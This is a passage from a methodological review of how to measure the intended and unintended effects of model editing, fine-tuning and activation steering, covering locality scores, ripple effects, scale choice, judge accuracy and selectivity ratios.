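0.80 log(0.80/0.45) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.30) + 0.19 log(0.19/0.25) ≈ 0.37.

Unlike the specificity score, KL reflects changes in the probabilities of words other than the old and new objects. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre also made "Vatican" more likely. On GPT-J, putting the edited statement in front of the prompts raised KL about fivefold for ROME, elevenfold for MEMIT and 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. The edited and original models receive the same prompt, so the extra sentence would not cause any divergence if there were no edit.

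*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much the standard specificity score can miss. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and varied the weight of MEMIT's penalty on changes to unrelated knowledge by a factor of 10,000. From the strictest setting to the loosest, KL rose from 0.015 to 0.552, and the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the model kept its top next token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. The standard specificity score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%. The unedited model scored 89.3%, slightly less than the model edited at the strictest setting.

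A looser penalty can also strengthen the edits, which may explain some of the extra drift. Even so, the standard score barely changed in the experiment when about a fifth of the top predictions changed.

Another popular test set, zsRE, has a more basic fault. Liu and colleagues asked the unedited Llama model 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions, and a judge found that only 33% of the answers agreed with the dataset. Testing whether an edit preserved the knowledge behind the other 67% makes little sense, because the model never had that knowledge. A common scoring method hides this by supplying the correct earlier words of each answer and checking whether the model predicts the next one. A model given "Massachusetts Institute of" hardly needs to know the fact in question to predict "Technology". Under this method, the model scored 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those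 it couldn't.

Liu and colleagues compute KL only at the end of the question, so it misses anything that goes wrong later in the answer. It also doesn't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless or desirable ones.

### Changes that logic requires

Editing one fact often requires changing related facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should also place it in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents RippleEdits, a benchmark with separate tests for facts that must change and facts that must stay the same.

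One of its examples gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of the six criteria concern required changes:

- Carminowe must now have Prince as a sibling.
- The professions of Prince's siblings must include Carminowe's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, must include Carminowe.
- The edit must also hold for Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson.

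The other two criteria protect existing facts. Tyka Nelson must remain Prince's sister, and Prince's mother must stay the same.

For a fairer test, Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions whose original answers the model had known. Editors that alter weights averaged between 38% and 66% over the six criteria. Accuracy was especially low on unrelated facts about the edited subject, such as who Prince's mother was. On GPT-2 XL, it was 34% for MEND, 38% for ROME and 39% for MEMIT. The unedited model knew all of these facts, so each editor broke more than 60% of them. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't detect this damage because they test facts about other subjects.

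The researchers also classified 200 failures of ROME on each of three models. The model kept its old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, it made a new error by giving an evasive answer such as "unknown", a wrong answer or irrelevant text.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction as two rates. The positive ripple rate is the share of required changes that the edited model makes. The negative ripple rate is the share of protected facts that the model answered correctly before the edit but incorrectly afterwards. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, the positive rate averaged 62.5% and the negative rate averaged 64.7%.

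Keeping the two rates separate makes comparisons easier to interpret. AlphaEdit, a newer method, made more of the required changes than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%) but also broke more protected facts (71.2% against 65.9%), so it may just make stronger edits. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to update related facts, did better than ROME on both rates, making 68.2% of the required changes and breaking 54.5% of the protected facts.

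Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, argue that an edit mainly affects facts whose internal representations are similar to the edited fact's, even if nothing connects them logically. They also argue that a fixed list of prompts will miss many of these facts. Their evidence is mixed because choosing test facts by similarity did not consistently reveal more damage than choosing them by factual links.

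### High locality in a broken model

A single edit can ruin a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied each CounterFact edit separately to the original model. They counted the model as collapsed if its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, exceeded 1,000. Single ROME edits caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. These cases are rare enough to go unnoticed in an average over thousands of edits.

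Locality did not identify them individually either. Two edits to GPT-2 XL had exactly the wrong scores. PIQA tests physical common sense, and guessing gives a score of 50%.

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of Motion: Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University: Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68.4 | 70.8% |

The unedited model has a perplexity of 68.4 and a PIQA accuracy of 70.8%. By comparison, the edit with a locality of 0 did no measurable general harm, while the edit with perfect locality left the model close to guessing. Locality is measured on a few short completions about unrelated facts, and a model can get those right even when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

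Yang and colleagues then applied 107 of the most troublesome edits in sequence. Nearly every combination of editor and model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was an exception, with a final perplexity of 72.9, but only 23 of its 107 edits had succeeded.

### Edits of moral judgements

The same scores have further problems when the target is not a fact. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) built more than 1,200 edits of moral judgements, drawn from four ethical theories. One edit changes what cheating in an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". Each edit has ten neighbourhood prompts describing similar actions to which the old judgement should still apply. They tested five editing techniques on GPT-2 XL.

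The usual locality score, which checks whether the model's answer stays the same, was identical for every technique. Ripa and Davies therefore replaced it with the absolute change in the probability of the answer, where lower is better. The averages over the four theories were:

| Technique | Efficacy | Action reworded | Verb reworded | Change on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
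| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

SERAC sends a prompt to a separate model only if a classifier labels it as covered by the edit, and IKE puts examples of the edit into the prompt. ROME disturbed the neighbours about half as much as LoRA, but it also applied the new judgement to less than a third as many rewordings of the action. It could have spilled over less because its edit was narrower rather than more selective.

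All the changes on neighbours are tiny, and Ripa and Davies describe their locality test as limited. An absolute change in probability will also be small whenever the model initially gave the word little probability. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower should leave the Louvre in Paris, because the two locations are separate facts, but no comparable fact determines whether a model that describes cheating as creative should describe plagiarism the same way. For moral edits, the researcher largely chooses which neighbours should stay unchanged.

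### Scores under realistic generation

Efficacy scores have also proved unreliable. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions, then let the edited models answer freely. With Llama-2-7B, six editing methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of the questions, whereas earlier evaluations had reported about 96%.

Those evaluations had given the models a lot of help. If the new answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" was "Horacio Coppola", the test supplied "Horacio" before scoring the next word. It also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, hiding whatever came next. One edited model correctly began an answer with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". For ROME on Llama-3-8B, with everything else unchanged, letting the model stop by itself reduced efficacy from 95.4% to 47.8%.

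Inflated efficacy makes an edit look stronger than it is, and therefore more selective for the same amount of spillover. GRACE, an editor that stores new facts in an external module, had an efficacy of 98.3% on Llama-2-7B under the old rules and 1.2% under realistic ones. After 1,000 edits in sequence, its locality was 100% but its realistic efficacy was 1.5%, so in ordinary use it did almost nothing. Simple fine-tuning reached an efficacy of 53.1% in the same test, but its locality was only 7.2%.

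Papers on new methods still rely on the three scores. *MetaKE* calls them the "standard triad", and *SCAN* (2026) adds MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, to check for general damage. The findings on collapse make that check worthwhile, but it doesn't correct the specificity score for strength.

More sensitive measures of specificity don't separate selectivity from strength either. When Liu and colleagues compared ten editors on CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WISE had by far the lowest KL divergence (0.09), but it had raised efficacy only from 7.6% to 18.0%. KL is more informative for editors of similar strength. EMMET and PMET both had an efficacy above 99%, with generalisation of 89.7% and 92.3%. Their standard specificity scores were also close, at 87.3% and 83.9%, but PMET's KL was more than twice EMMET's (1.15 against 0.54).

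## On what scale should intended and unintended changes be compared?

T and O usually come from different tests. In the insecure-code experiment, T came from coding tasks and O from open-ended questions. The tests differ in their prompts and scoring rules, and often in their base rates (the model's rates before fine-tuning). A rise of ten percentage points can therefore mean different things on the two tests, and which change looks larger can depend on the scale.

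### Four scales

In these formulas, p is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and p′ is the rate afterwards.

A change in **percentage points** is the difference p′ − p, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts the same as a rise from 80% to 90%.

**Share of headroom** divides the rise by the room the rate had left:

(p′ − p) / (1 − p).

EMERGE, the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, divides the change in the rate of harmful answers by the room the rate had left to rise. A rise from 80% to 90% therefore scores 0.5, while a rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.11. If no harmful answer became harmless, the score is the share of previously harmless answers that training made harmful. The formula works less well for falls. A fall from 70% to 40% scores −1, but the reverse rise scores only 0.5.

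**Log-odds** compare how often a behaviour occurs with how often it does not:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) − log(p / (1 − p)).

A rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds grew, so doubling the odds scores 0.69 whatever the starting rate.

**Standard deviations** express a change relative to the usual spread of scores. Hunter and colleagues use a version they call logit-z, which starts from a judge's scores between 0 and 100. For trait B in model X, it is

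z_B(X) = (1/σ_B) · (average over prompts q of logit((s_B(X, q) + 0.5) / 101)),

where logit(u) = log(u / (1 − u)). Here s_B(X, q) is the judge's score for the model's answer to prompt q. Adding 0.5 and dividing by 101 keeps the fraction away from 0 and 1, where the logit would be infinite. A score of 0 becomes −5.3, a score of 50 becomes 0 and a score of 100 becomes 5.3. The divisor σ_B is the standard deviation of these logits over all prompts, taken across the starting model and every model that the researchers derived from it with the same technique. The change in trait B is z_B(M′) − z_B(M).

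The logit stretches the ends of the judge's scale. Before division by σ_B, a rise from 0 to 10 counts as 3.1 and a rise from 50 to 60 as 0.4. Dividing by σ_B makes each result depend on the other models in the study. If they had varied twice as much on trait B, σ_B would be larger and the same fine-tune would appear to have changed the trait less.

### One fine-tune on three scales

Suppose fine-tuning raises the target behaviour from 10% to 50% and an off-target behaviour from 1% to 9%.

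| Scale | On-target change T | Off-target change O | T divided by O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Share of headroom | 0.44 | 0.08 | 5.5 |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 2.28 | 0.96 |

The target behaviour moved at least five times as far as the off-target behaviour in percentage points and in headroom, but slightly less far in log-odds, which reverses the conclusion.

On the log-odds scale, these figures are about what one would expect from training that pushed both behaviours equally hard. Training multiplied the odds of the target behaviour by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1. If it had also multiplied the off-target odds by 9, the off-target rate would have risen from 1% to 8.3%, close to the actual 9%.

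There is some reason to think that training might shift a behaviour's log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever its starting rate. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so adding a fixed amount to one token's score shifts its log-odds by that amount. But a misalignment rate is an average over whole answers to many prompts, so it follows this rule only loosely.

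Logit-z can't be calculated from these four rates because it requires the individual scores. If the judge gave only scores of 0 and 100, and σ were calculated over only the two models, the changes would be 0.87 and 0.37, making T a little over twice O. With such scores, logit-z is the change in percentage points divided by a standard deviation, so despite its name it behaves quite differently from the log-odds of a rate.

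### Removable interactions

Psychologists encountered this problem decades ago when studying interactions. An interaction exists when the effect of one factor depends on another. If fine-tuning changed the target behaviour more than it changed other behaviour, that is an interaction, because the effect of training depends on which behaviour is tested.

In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) used an invented memory experiment to show that a larger drop in recall need not mean faster forgetting. Between 5 and 20 seconds, recall drops more in one condition than in the other. But the theory concerns the quality of the information in memory, and the probability of a correct answer may not rise linearly with that quality. Loftus drew four possible relationships between the two. Under two of them, people forget faster in the condition with the larger drop. Under another, they forget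 equally fast in both conditions, and under the last, they forget more slowly in the condition with the larger drop. We can't tell from the recall data alone which relationship is right.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal increases in speed save unequal amounts of time.

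An interaction is removable if some monotonic change of scale, one that keeps higher values higher, can make it disappear. Only crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions on one factor depends on the other factor, are nonremovable. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable.

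The example with rates of 10% to 50% and 1% to 9% is removable because both rates rise and the target rate is higher both before and after training. If the target instead rose from 2% to 80% and the off-target behaviour from 20% to 25%, the target's range would contain the whole off-target range. Any monotonic scale applied to both rates would then show a larger change on target.

That guarantee holds only if both tests share a scale. Loftus was writing about a single measure, such as the probability of recall, but T and O may come from different judges with different instructions, and logit-z uses a different σ for each trait. If each test can have its own scale, we can tell from the numbers alone which way each rate moved, but not whether T is larger than O, even in a crossover. Anyone who claims that T exceeds O is therefore also claiming that the two tests use comparable units.

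### Tests with unequal discriminating power

Another problem comes from research on schizophrenia. Patients tended to do worse than other people on almost every kind of task, so researchers looked for tasks on which they did especially badly. Chapman and Chapman (1973), in *Problems in the measurement of cognitive deficit*, argued that many of the resulting findings were artefacts. If one test is more reliable than another, less able people will show a larger deficit on it, so a general deficit looks like a specific one.

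Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, add that the largest differences appear on tests with high reliability and high variance, which tend to consist of moderately difficult items. They also note that the problem affects comparisons between conditions as well as between groups of people. Fine-tuning is a condition, so the argument applies to T and O. A change that is equally strong everywhere will look selective if the target test is more sensitive to it.

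A judge's errors can produce this illusion. Suppose fine-tuning raises the true rate of harmful answers from 10% to 50% on both tests, so it isn't selective at all. On the target test, the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. On the off-target test, it flags 60% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones. The measured target rate then rises from 13.5% to 47.5%, and the measured off-target rate from 24% to 40%. In general,

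measured change = (h − f) × true change,

where h is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. T comes out at 34 points and O at 16. No choice of scale repairs this, since T divided by O is 2.1 in percentage points, 1.9 in headroom and 2.4 in log-odds, when a fair comparison would give 1.

Real judges vary in accuracy between behaviours. Domingues and colleagues compared their two judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For Llama-3.1-70B, kappa was 1.00 on anti-human sentiment, 0.44 on deception and 0.30 on help with weapons. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was 0.72, 0.36 and 0.30. Help with weapons also changed least after fine-tuning, possibly in part because the test for it was less accurate. However, deception changed a lot despite low agreement, and each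 kappa is based on only 14 to 32 answers.

The Chapmans' remedy was to match the tests on reliability, score distribution and item difficulty, using only healthy subjects. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* applies a similar check to an experimental condition, comparing the effect of anxiety on verbal and spatial memory tasks. The researchers estimated each task's discriminating power by multiplying the variance of people's accuracy in calm baseline runs by the task's reliability, which gave 33.4 for the verbal task and 49.3 for the spatial one. They treated the tasks as equally sensitive because the difference was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence when the spatial figure is almost 50% larger.

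This recipe doesn't transfer directly to fine-tuning. Reliability usually concerns differences between people, and a fine-tuning study may have only one starting model. If that model also gives almost no harmful answers, its results are little help in judging how well a test detects harm. It would be more informative to apply the same broad change for both tests, such as a system prompt instructing the model to behave harmfully, and measure how much each rate changes. If one rate barely changes, a small O on that test is poor evidence of selectivity.

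Dividing by σ, as logit-z does, only partly corrects for this. A trait whose scores vary widely gets a larger divisor, which makes it more comparable with the others. But σ also includes differences between prompts and random errors by the judge, so a noisy test has a larger σ, and dividing by it makes real changes look smaller.

### Floors and ceilings

A rate can barely fall if it starts near 0% or rise if it starts near 100%. Deception in EMERGE shows how much a high base rate can matter. Domingues and colleagues report base rates of 0.46 to 0.70, although their results for individual models start at 0.40. The table shows four of the models, with changes averaged over the 13 training datasets. The log-odds are calculated from the average rates before and after training.

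| Model | Base rate | Rise in percentage points | Share of headroom | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 57.8% | 27.3 | 0.641 | 1.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 35.3 | 0.587 | 1.52 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.3% | 12.3 | 0.425 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 17.8 | 0.408 | 0.80 |

Gemma-4-31B's rate rose by fewer percentage points than Qwen3-8B's, but by a slightly larger share of its headroom. The ranking of Ministral and Gemma-3-12B reverses between these two scales in the same way. Log-odds give the same ranking as percentage points for both pairs, so only the headroom scale makes the model with the higher base rate look more susceptible.

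The choice of scale also affects averages over several behaviours. Deception makes up 71% of the total change across Gemma-4-31B's eight behaviours when measured in headroom, but only 43% in percentage points. However, averaging the eight rises in percentage points ranks all eight models in the same order as EMERGE's headroom scores.

Anti-human sentiment is at the other end, with base rates between 0.0% and 0.6%, so this test could hardly detect a fine-tune that made models less hostile to humans. Log-odds are also unstable here because the log-odds of zero are infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to both the harmful and harmless counts, but the result then depends on the size of the test. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers before training and 6% afterwards. With the fix, the change in log-odds is 2.6 if each test has 100 answers and 6.2 if each has 4,000.

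Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against treating a missing effect near a floor or ceiling as evidence of no effect, because small differences are very hard to detect there. Hunter and colleagues applied a rule of this kind when they tested whether spillover between two traits was symmetric. They classed a trait as at a floor or ceiling if more than half of its baseline scores were at most 5 or at least 95. If such a trait moved by less than 0.1 in logit-z, they left that comparison out because the trait could have moved in only one direction.

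Avoiding extreme rates doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same reversals can occur in the middle of the range. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe floors and ceilings as one symptom of the wider difficulty with scales.

### Choosing a scale for a purpose

For deciding whether to release a model, the natural choice is to report changes in percentage points, together with the final rate. Loftus's objection has little force here because the quantity of interest is the rate itself rather than something inferred from it.

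Headroom is suitable for measuring how much of a model's good behaviour the training destroyed, especially when the models being compared started with different amounts of it. Its main weakness is that it exaggerates small rises from high base rates.

Log-odds are more useful for studying how training generalises, particularly to rare behaviours. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is only 0.9 percentage points, but it makes a harmful answer ten times as common. That increase could matter a great deal for a product with millions of users, or for a behaviour as serious as helping to build a weapon. However, using log-odds requires enough answers to estimate the low rate well, and it can make a change that is trivial in practice look dramatic.

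Logit-z suits studies that score many traits on a graded scale, where counting misaligned answers would discard information. It is less suitable for comparing figures across studies because each study has its own σ.

It is best to choose a scale before seeing the results and to publish the rates before and after training for each test, so that readers can convert the changes to whichever scale they prefer. Domingues and colleagues publish their base rates and raw differences, so readers can check their deception scores on other scales.

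### Conclusions that hold on every scale

Comparisons between fine-tunes of the same starting model are safer than comparisons between T and O. Suppose two fine-tunes raise the same off-target rate from 1%, one to 5% and the other to 9%. The second has more spillover on any monotonic scale. If its on-target change is smaller, or equal, as it is for models B and C in the opening example, the second is also less selective on every such scale. By contrast, the claim that models A and B were equally selective depended on dividing percentage points by percentage points.

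The choice of scale can reverse which of two fine-tunes looks more selective. Suppose the stronger fine-tune raises the target rate from 10% to 50% and the off-target rate from 1% to 9%, while the weaker one raises them from 10% to 30% and from 1% to 4.5%. In percentage points, the ratio of target to off-target change (T/O) is 5.0 for the stronger fine-tune and 5.7 for the weaker one, so the weaker one looks more selective. In log-odds, the ratios are 0.96 and 0.88, so the stronger one does.

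Averages over several off-target behaviours also lose this protection. Suppose model X raises one behaviour from 1% to 9% and another from 50% to 52%, while model Y raises them from 1% to 3% and from 50% to 60%. The average rise is 5 percentage points for X and 6 for Y, but in log-odds it is 1.18 for X and 0.76 for Y. A conclusion about which model changed less is independent of the scale only if that model has a smaller or equal change on every behaviour in the average.

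State-trace analysis, a method from psychology, relies only on the order of results. As *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* explains, it plots average results on one test against average results on another and looks for departures from a single monotonic curve. Several well-known findings of separate mental processes depended on assuming a linear scale and disappeared under this analysis.

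The same plot could compare fine-tunes made by two training methods, with the target rate on the horizontal axis and an off-target rate on the vertical axis. If all the points fit one rising curve, the data provide no evidence that either method is more selective. If one method's points lie higher at the same target rates, by more than sampling error can explain, that method has more spillover on every monotonic scale, because stretching an axis changes the distances between points but not their order.

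## What does a selectivity ratio show, and when does it mislead?

Three simple formulas combine T and O into one number. The selectivity ratio is T/O, the spillover ratio is its inverse, O/T, and the selectivity difference is T − O. For the three invented models from the opening example, they give:

| Model | T | O | T/O | O/T | T − O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 15 |
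| C | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 10 |

The difference makes A look four times as selective as B, although both have the same ratio. If spillover is a fixed share c of on-target change, so that O = cT, then

T − O = (1 − c)T,

which doubles whenever T doubles. The difference therefore still contains the strength that a measure of selectivity is supposed to remove.

The ratio T/O removes the effect of strength only if spillover (O) is proportional to the on-target effect (T). Calling A and B equally selective assumes that it is. The next table shows T/O for three imaginary training methods. All three reach 20 points of spillover at 80 points on target, but their spillover grows differently up to that point.

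| T | O = 0.25T | O = 4 + 0.2T | O = T²/320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 32 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If training adds a fixed amount of spillover at every strength (the middle column of ratios), weak training looks unselective. Drift, the off-target change that occurs whichever behaviour is trained, could add this fixed amount. If spillover appears late in training (the right-hand column), weak training looks extremely selective. A researcher who measured each method once, at different strengths, could therefore rank the methods in almost any order.

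### A difference measure for steering

Researchers who steer models by shifting their internal activations have used both kinds of measure. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered answers to questions about climate change towards one of four values, such as accuracy or social justice. A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose which emphasised a given value more. The target effect is the share of comparisons that the steered answer wins on the intended value, counting ties as half, and spillover is its average share on the other three. With no effect, both would be 50%. The net steering effect is the target effect minus spillover.

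They also applied the same steering directions to Llama-3.2-3B at five strengths. The last column below shows the results recalculated as T/O, with both changes measured from 50%.

| Steering strength | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect | T/O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.5% | 63.1% | −0.6 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 65.6% | 64.6% | 1.0 | 1.07 |
| 26 | 68.1% | 63.7% | 4.4 | 1.32 |
| 35 | 71.9% | 64.8% | 7.1 | 1.48 |
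| 45 | 74.4% | 62.7% | 11.7 | 1.92 |

Only the strength changed between rows, and the net effect rose from about zero to 11.7 points. Pan and colleagues argue that more strength amplifies the target effect and leakage proportionally, because the overlap between the steering directions fixes their ratio. In this sweep, though, leakage stayed roughly flat while the target effect grew, so the ratio rose too. Each row uses only 20 questions, and they warn that a 10-point swing between neighbouring strengths is within the noise. The steady rise is therefore suggestive but weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

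Another weakness of a difference is that it can rise mostly because spillover falls. In their main experiment on 200 questions, correcting the steering for the overlap between directions raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points, but the target effect rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. Most of the gain came from spillover, which fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, so the corrected steering actively reduced emphasis on the other values.

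Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. Someone who wants an answer about social justice and nothing else may welcome it. But if O is the size of any off-target change, a fall of 7 points is as much spillover as a rise of 7. On these averages, T/O is about 9 without the correction and about 1 with it, which reverses the paper's ranking. The averages probably make both versions look more selective than they are, since a rise in one value can cancel a fall in another. Even so, readers should know whether a measure gives a better score for suppressing other values before they rely on it.

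### Collateral per unit of effect

Duan used a ratio instead. Steering a single internal feature changes the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens, and it also changes other features further along in the network. The measure is

collateral per effect = C / (E + ε),

where C is the average number of monitored downstream features that moved by more than 0.05, E is the average size of the change in the token scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is a spillover ratio, with low values meaning cleaner steering.

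C counts features that cross a threshold, so there is little reason to expect it to grow in proportion to strength. Gentle steering may leave most features just under 0.05, and slightly stronger steering may push many over at once. In GPT-2, doubling the steering strength from 0.5 to 1 raised the collateral per effect of one group of features from 0.76 to 1.71. If the effect on the token scores also doubled, the number of disturbed features rose about 4.5-fold.

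This matters for Duan's main question, which was whether cheap statistics can identify clean features before anyone steers with them. Duan compared features that the statistics marked as clean with features they marked as messy, and checked afterwards whether the two groups had similar effects on the output. The check separates convincing results from doubtful ones:

| Model | Effect, clean / messy | p for effect | Collateral per effect, clean / messy | p for collateral |
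|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 3.52 / 3.80 | 0.12 | 3.49 / 4.01 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-70M | 37.6 / 32.9 | 0.002 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 34.2 / 33.7 | 0.044 | 0.433 / 0.450 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.82 / 12.85 | 0.74 | 0.209 / 0.281 | 0.0001 |

The best evidence comes from Llama, where the groups had effects of almost the same size, so strength can't explain why the clean features caused a quarter less collateral disturbance. In Pythia, the clean features disturbed more downstream features (25.9 against 23.3), and their selectivity ratio was slightly better only because their effects were larger.

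GPT-2 passed the check, but a difference that isn't significant in groups of 32 features may still matter. The clean group's effect was about 8% smaller. If collateral per effect rises with strength between features as steeply as it did in the sweep, that gap alone would lower the clean group's ratio by about 9%, compared with the 13% observed. One result from the sweep is consistent with this concern, as the clean group's advantage was no longer significant at a strength of 2.

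Duan's figures also have no natural reference point, because C is a number of features and E is a distance between lists of token scores. The values 3.49 and 0.209 therefore don't show that GPT-2 steers seventeen times less cleanly than Llama.

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) reports progress towards the target at a fixed dose and, separately, the KL divergence on a shared panel of 32 prompts, rather than dividing one by the other. This is less convenient than one score, but readers can still calculate a ratio, and they couldn't recover the two numbers if only the ratio were published.

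### A spillover ratio across 237 runs

The largest collection of spillover ratios comes from Hunter and colleagues, who measured how raising one trait changed 23 others. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant), and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They had no system-prompt runs for the base model and no runs with examples in the prompt for Nemotron, which left ten combinations of model and technique. With 24 traits, that made 240 runs, of which 216 succeeded. They added 21 fine-tuning runs that lowered a trait, seven for each model, for a total of 237.

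Each trait had at least 100 test questions. The judge discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait and scored the rest. Before the experiment, the researchers scored every reference answer on every other trait, and they replaced questions that mixed several traits. This reduced the spillover built into the tests, although the researchers acknowledge that natural answers never express one trait cleanly.

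For each run, O/T is the average absolute change in the 23 other traits, measured on the logit-z scale, divided by the change in the target trait. The median O/T was 0.27, which corresponds to a T/O of 3.7. The target trait moved further than the average other trait in all but three runs. When runs were grouped by technique, model type or direction of change, the median O/T ranged from 0.20 to 0.31.

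Averaging over 23 traits can make spillover look smaller than it is. At the median ratio of 0.27, the changes in the 23 other traits add up to about six times the change in the chosen one (23 × 0.27 = 6.2). Some traits are closely related, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, so some spillover between them is to be expected.

Hunter and colleagues plot O against T for all 237 runs and describe the relationship as "proportionally more" spillover with stronger elicitation. The statistics they report with the plot, a median ratio and a rank correlation of 0.45, don't establish proportionality. If O were exactly 0.27T in every run, the correlation would be 1. A correlation of 0.45 means that the ratio varied a good deal between runs, but it doesn't show whether the ratio varied with strength. If O were 0.2 + 0.1T, for example, it would rise with T, as observed, but O/T would fall from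 0.30 at T = 1 to 0.17 at T = 3.

The obvious test, plotting O/T against T, is biased because T appears on both axes. A run whose T is overestimated by chance moves to the right and gets a lower ratio, so measurement noise alone produces a downward slope. A researcher can avoid this by splitting the target prompts in half, using one half to calculate the ratio and the other to measure strength.

### Spillover from noise alone

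Averaging absolute changes prevents rises and falls from cancelling, but it also turns random error into apparent spillover. Suppose a fine-tune changes no off-target behaviour at all. Each measured change will still be a little above or below zero, and its absolute value is positive either way. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error s, the expected absolute change is

s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80s.

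If off-target behaviours have a true rate of 20% both before and after training, and each is tested on 100 answers per model, the standard error of a change is 5.7 percentage points and the expected O is 4.5 points. A fine-tune with a T of 20 and no spillover would then get a T/O of about 4.4, close to model B's. With a T of 80 and no spillover, the ratio would be about 18. Noise therefore gives weaker fine-tunes lower ratios, just as a fixed amount of drift does.

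Testing more behaviours doesn't help, because the average simply settles closer to 4.5. More answers per behaviour do help, and four times as many would halve it. Another remedy is to work with squares, since random error adds a known amount to the expected square of a change. If d is the measured change in a behaviour and s its standard error, a corrected measure is

O = √(average of (d² − s²)),

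set to zero if the average is negative. This measures the typical size of the changes slightly differently, giving more weight to large ones, and it corrects only for the errors that s includes. Sampling error is easy to estimate, but variation between repeated training runs requires repeated runs.

The problem is probably small in Hunter and colleagues' data, except in their weakest runs. Because logit-z divides by the spread of scores, sampling error with 100 scored answers per trait should add at most about 0.11 to O. That is 6% of an on-target change of 2, but more than half of an on-target change of 0.2. They ran each combination of trait, technique and model only once, so run-to-run variation could add more.

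### Leaving out failed runs

Hunter and colleagues excluded runs that moved their own trait by less than 0.2 in the intended direction. Some such rule is necessary because O/T can take almost any value when T is close to zero, and has no sensible meaning when T is negative. But the remaining figures describe only runs that moved their own trait by at least 0.2 in the intended direction.

Weak runs tend to have high spillover ratios, because noise and drift keep O above zero while T shrinks. Dropping them therefore lowers the average ratio. The median is fairly robust to this. Even if all 24 excluded runs had ratios above it, including them would only move the median to about the 55th percentile of the runs that were kept. But a single run with a T of 0.01 could dominate a mean.

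The cut-off also introduces a subtler bias. A run with a true T of 0.2 stays in the data if chance raises its measured T and drops out if chance lowers it. The borderline runs that remain therefore have inflated on-target changes, which makes their spillover ratios too low.

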